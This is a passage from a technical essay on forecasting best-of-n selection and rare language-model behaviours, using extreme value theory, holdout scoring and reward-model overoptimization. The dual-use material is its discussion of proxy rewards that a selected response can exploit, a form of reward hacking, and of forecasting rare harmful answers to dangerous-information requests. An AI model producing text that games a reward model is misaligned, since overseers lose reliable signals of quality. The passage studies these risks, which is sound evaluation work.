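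A weaker version does hold. If the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, the best-of-n curve also changes direction at most once. But checking that condition requires true rewards for the highest-scoring responses, including those too rare to appear in the pool.

Their method for finding the peak needs true rewards as well. It takes a set of responses with both scores and solves for the n at which the average true reward stops rising. In their toy example, a response at position x in the proxy's ranking has a true reward proportional to $x^{12}(1-x)$. The best-of-n average is then proportional to

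$$\frac{n}{(n+12)(n+13)},$$

which is highest at n = 12 and n = 13. The true reward declines only above position 12/13, in the top 8% of responses. A pool of 64 contains about five of those, so nearly all the evidence that larger n would do harm comes from about five ratings.

### A line through the ten highest values

Extreme value theory also suggests a way to extrapolate without modelling the whole distribution. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models that behave well in a small test but may misbehave once users have sent them many more queries. They measured how likely each of a few hundred queries was to produce a particular unwanted behaviour, then used those probabilities to forecast the highest probability among tens of thousands of queries.

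They first convert each probability p to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with p. For many distributions, the score that one query in n exceeds is nearly a straight line in log n once n is large:

$$Q_\psi(n) \approx a + b\log n.$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the larger n.

Suppose the top 1% of test queries have a probability of at least $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% have at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third, from $-6$ to $-4$, when n grows tenfold, and the straight line means it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000.

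The main test used requests for dangerous information and four language models. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error over the main test was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average.

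They compared this method with one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, using their average and standard deviation. The normal fit had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, against 34% for the line. Going from 100 to 1,000 test queries cut its error by only 0.08 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.68 for the line. Most of the extra queries were ordinary ones, which improve an estimate of the average but contain little information about the extremes.

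These are forecasts of how likely a behaviour is across different queries. Jones and colleagues did not forecast reward scores or compare responses to one prompt. Using the method for best-of-n would require several things to hold:

- The larger pool must come from the same prompt, base policy and temperature. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that test queries and later queries come from one distribution.
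- The highest scores in the pool must already lie on the part of the tail that continues to larger n.
- The scores must be on a scale where the top values rise in a straight line with log n. The conversion above is for probabilities, and nothing guarantees that raw reward scores behave in the same way.

Gaussian scores nearly meet the last condition. One draw in 100 exceeds 2.33 standard deviations and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. A line through these points predicts 4.62 for one in 100,000, but the true value is 4.26, and a score of 4.62 takes about 500,000 draws. Chance adds to the error, because ten values determine the slope only to within about 30% at best. Over this distance, that is an error of about half a standard deviation, larger than the error from the curve's shape.

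Even an accurate forecast of the top score wouldn't show what the top response looks like. To predict that, an inspector could fit one line to responses with a feature and another to responses without it, then look for the n where the lines cross. This is the same as the tail competition, but with a feature in place of correctness. The method needs at least ten high-scoring responses of each kind, and errors in both slopes affect the crossing point.

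Jones and colleagues similarly used forecasts to predict whether a cheaper or a more expensive language model would write the most effective query for a fixed budget. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the more common answer would have been right in 54%. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Predicting which of two tails will produce the more extreme sample is therefore hard unless the difference is large.

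### Selecting and evaluating with the same scores

Forecasts also go wrong if the measurements at moderate n are too optimistic. Some judges, including language models that grade with sampling switched on, score the same response differently each time. If all the responses are equally good, best-of-n picks the one that happened to score highest. That score's excess over the true value grows with n, like the noise in the earlier Gaussian example, so the curve appears to improve even though the selected responses are no better.

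Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, avoid this by never evaluating a winner with the scores that selected it. With three scores for each response, the method works as follows:

1. Select a winner using the average of the first two scores, and record its third score.
2. Repeat with each of the other scores held out in turn.
3. Average the three recorded scores.

They combine this with the subset weights described earlier, so one pool still covers every smaller n. If the repeated scores are independent and their distributions don't change, the result is an unbiased estimate of the average score the judge would give the winner selected with two scores per response. Shah and Li prove that no estimate from the same three scores can be unbiased for selection that uses all three, unless it makes further assumptions about the scores. Scoring the winner of that selection once more gives an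 unbiased estimate without those assumptions.

They tested the method only on synthetic scores. In one test, they gave each of eight candidates four noisy scores and selected a candidate using one score from each. Reusing the selection scores gave a typical error of 0.85, compared with 0.24 when they rotated the held-out scores. Doubling the number of scores per candidate barely changed the error from reuse, which was 0.83, but reduced the error from rotation to 0.14.

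Most reward models give a response the same score every time, so splitting repeated scores doesn't help. A response that the model overrates keeps its high score on every repeat. Shah and Li's tests with correlated errors show a milder form of this problem. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.4 and repeated scores of a response had a correlation of 0.8, the holdout estimate was too high by 0.24. The method also doesn't correct a judge whose average opinion differs from people's.

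Someone who reads the winners for 100 prompts, notices a striking feature and counts it in those same winners will tend to overestimate how common it is. Finding the feature in 50 of the prompts and counting it in the other 50 avoids this bias. Similarly, choosing the n with the highest gold reward on one half of the prompts and measuring that reward on the other half avoids overestimating the reward.

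### Text that is missing from the pool

Suppose the base policy writes a certain kind of text once in 10,000 responses, and the reward model scores it above everything else. A pool of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing none of it. The ten highest scores then all belong to other kinds of text, and extending a line through them predicts somewhat higher scores from those same kinds. At n = 100,000, the highest-scoring response will almost certainly be of the kind missing from the pool.

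Fitting a better curve or using a stricter holdout wouldn't help. If another reward model gave that text the lowest possible score and scored everything else the same as this one, both models would give the pool identical scores. Any method that uses only those responses and scores would then make the same forecast for both models, even though their winners at n = 100,000 would be different.
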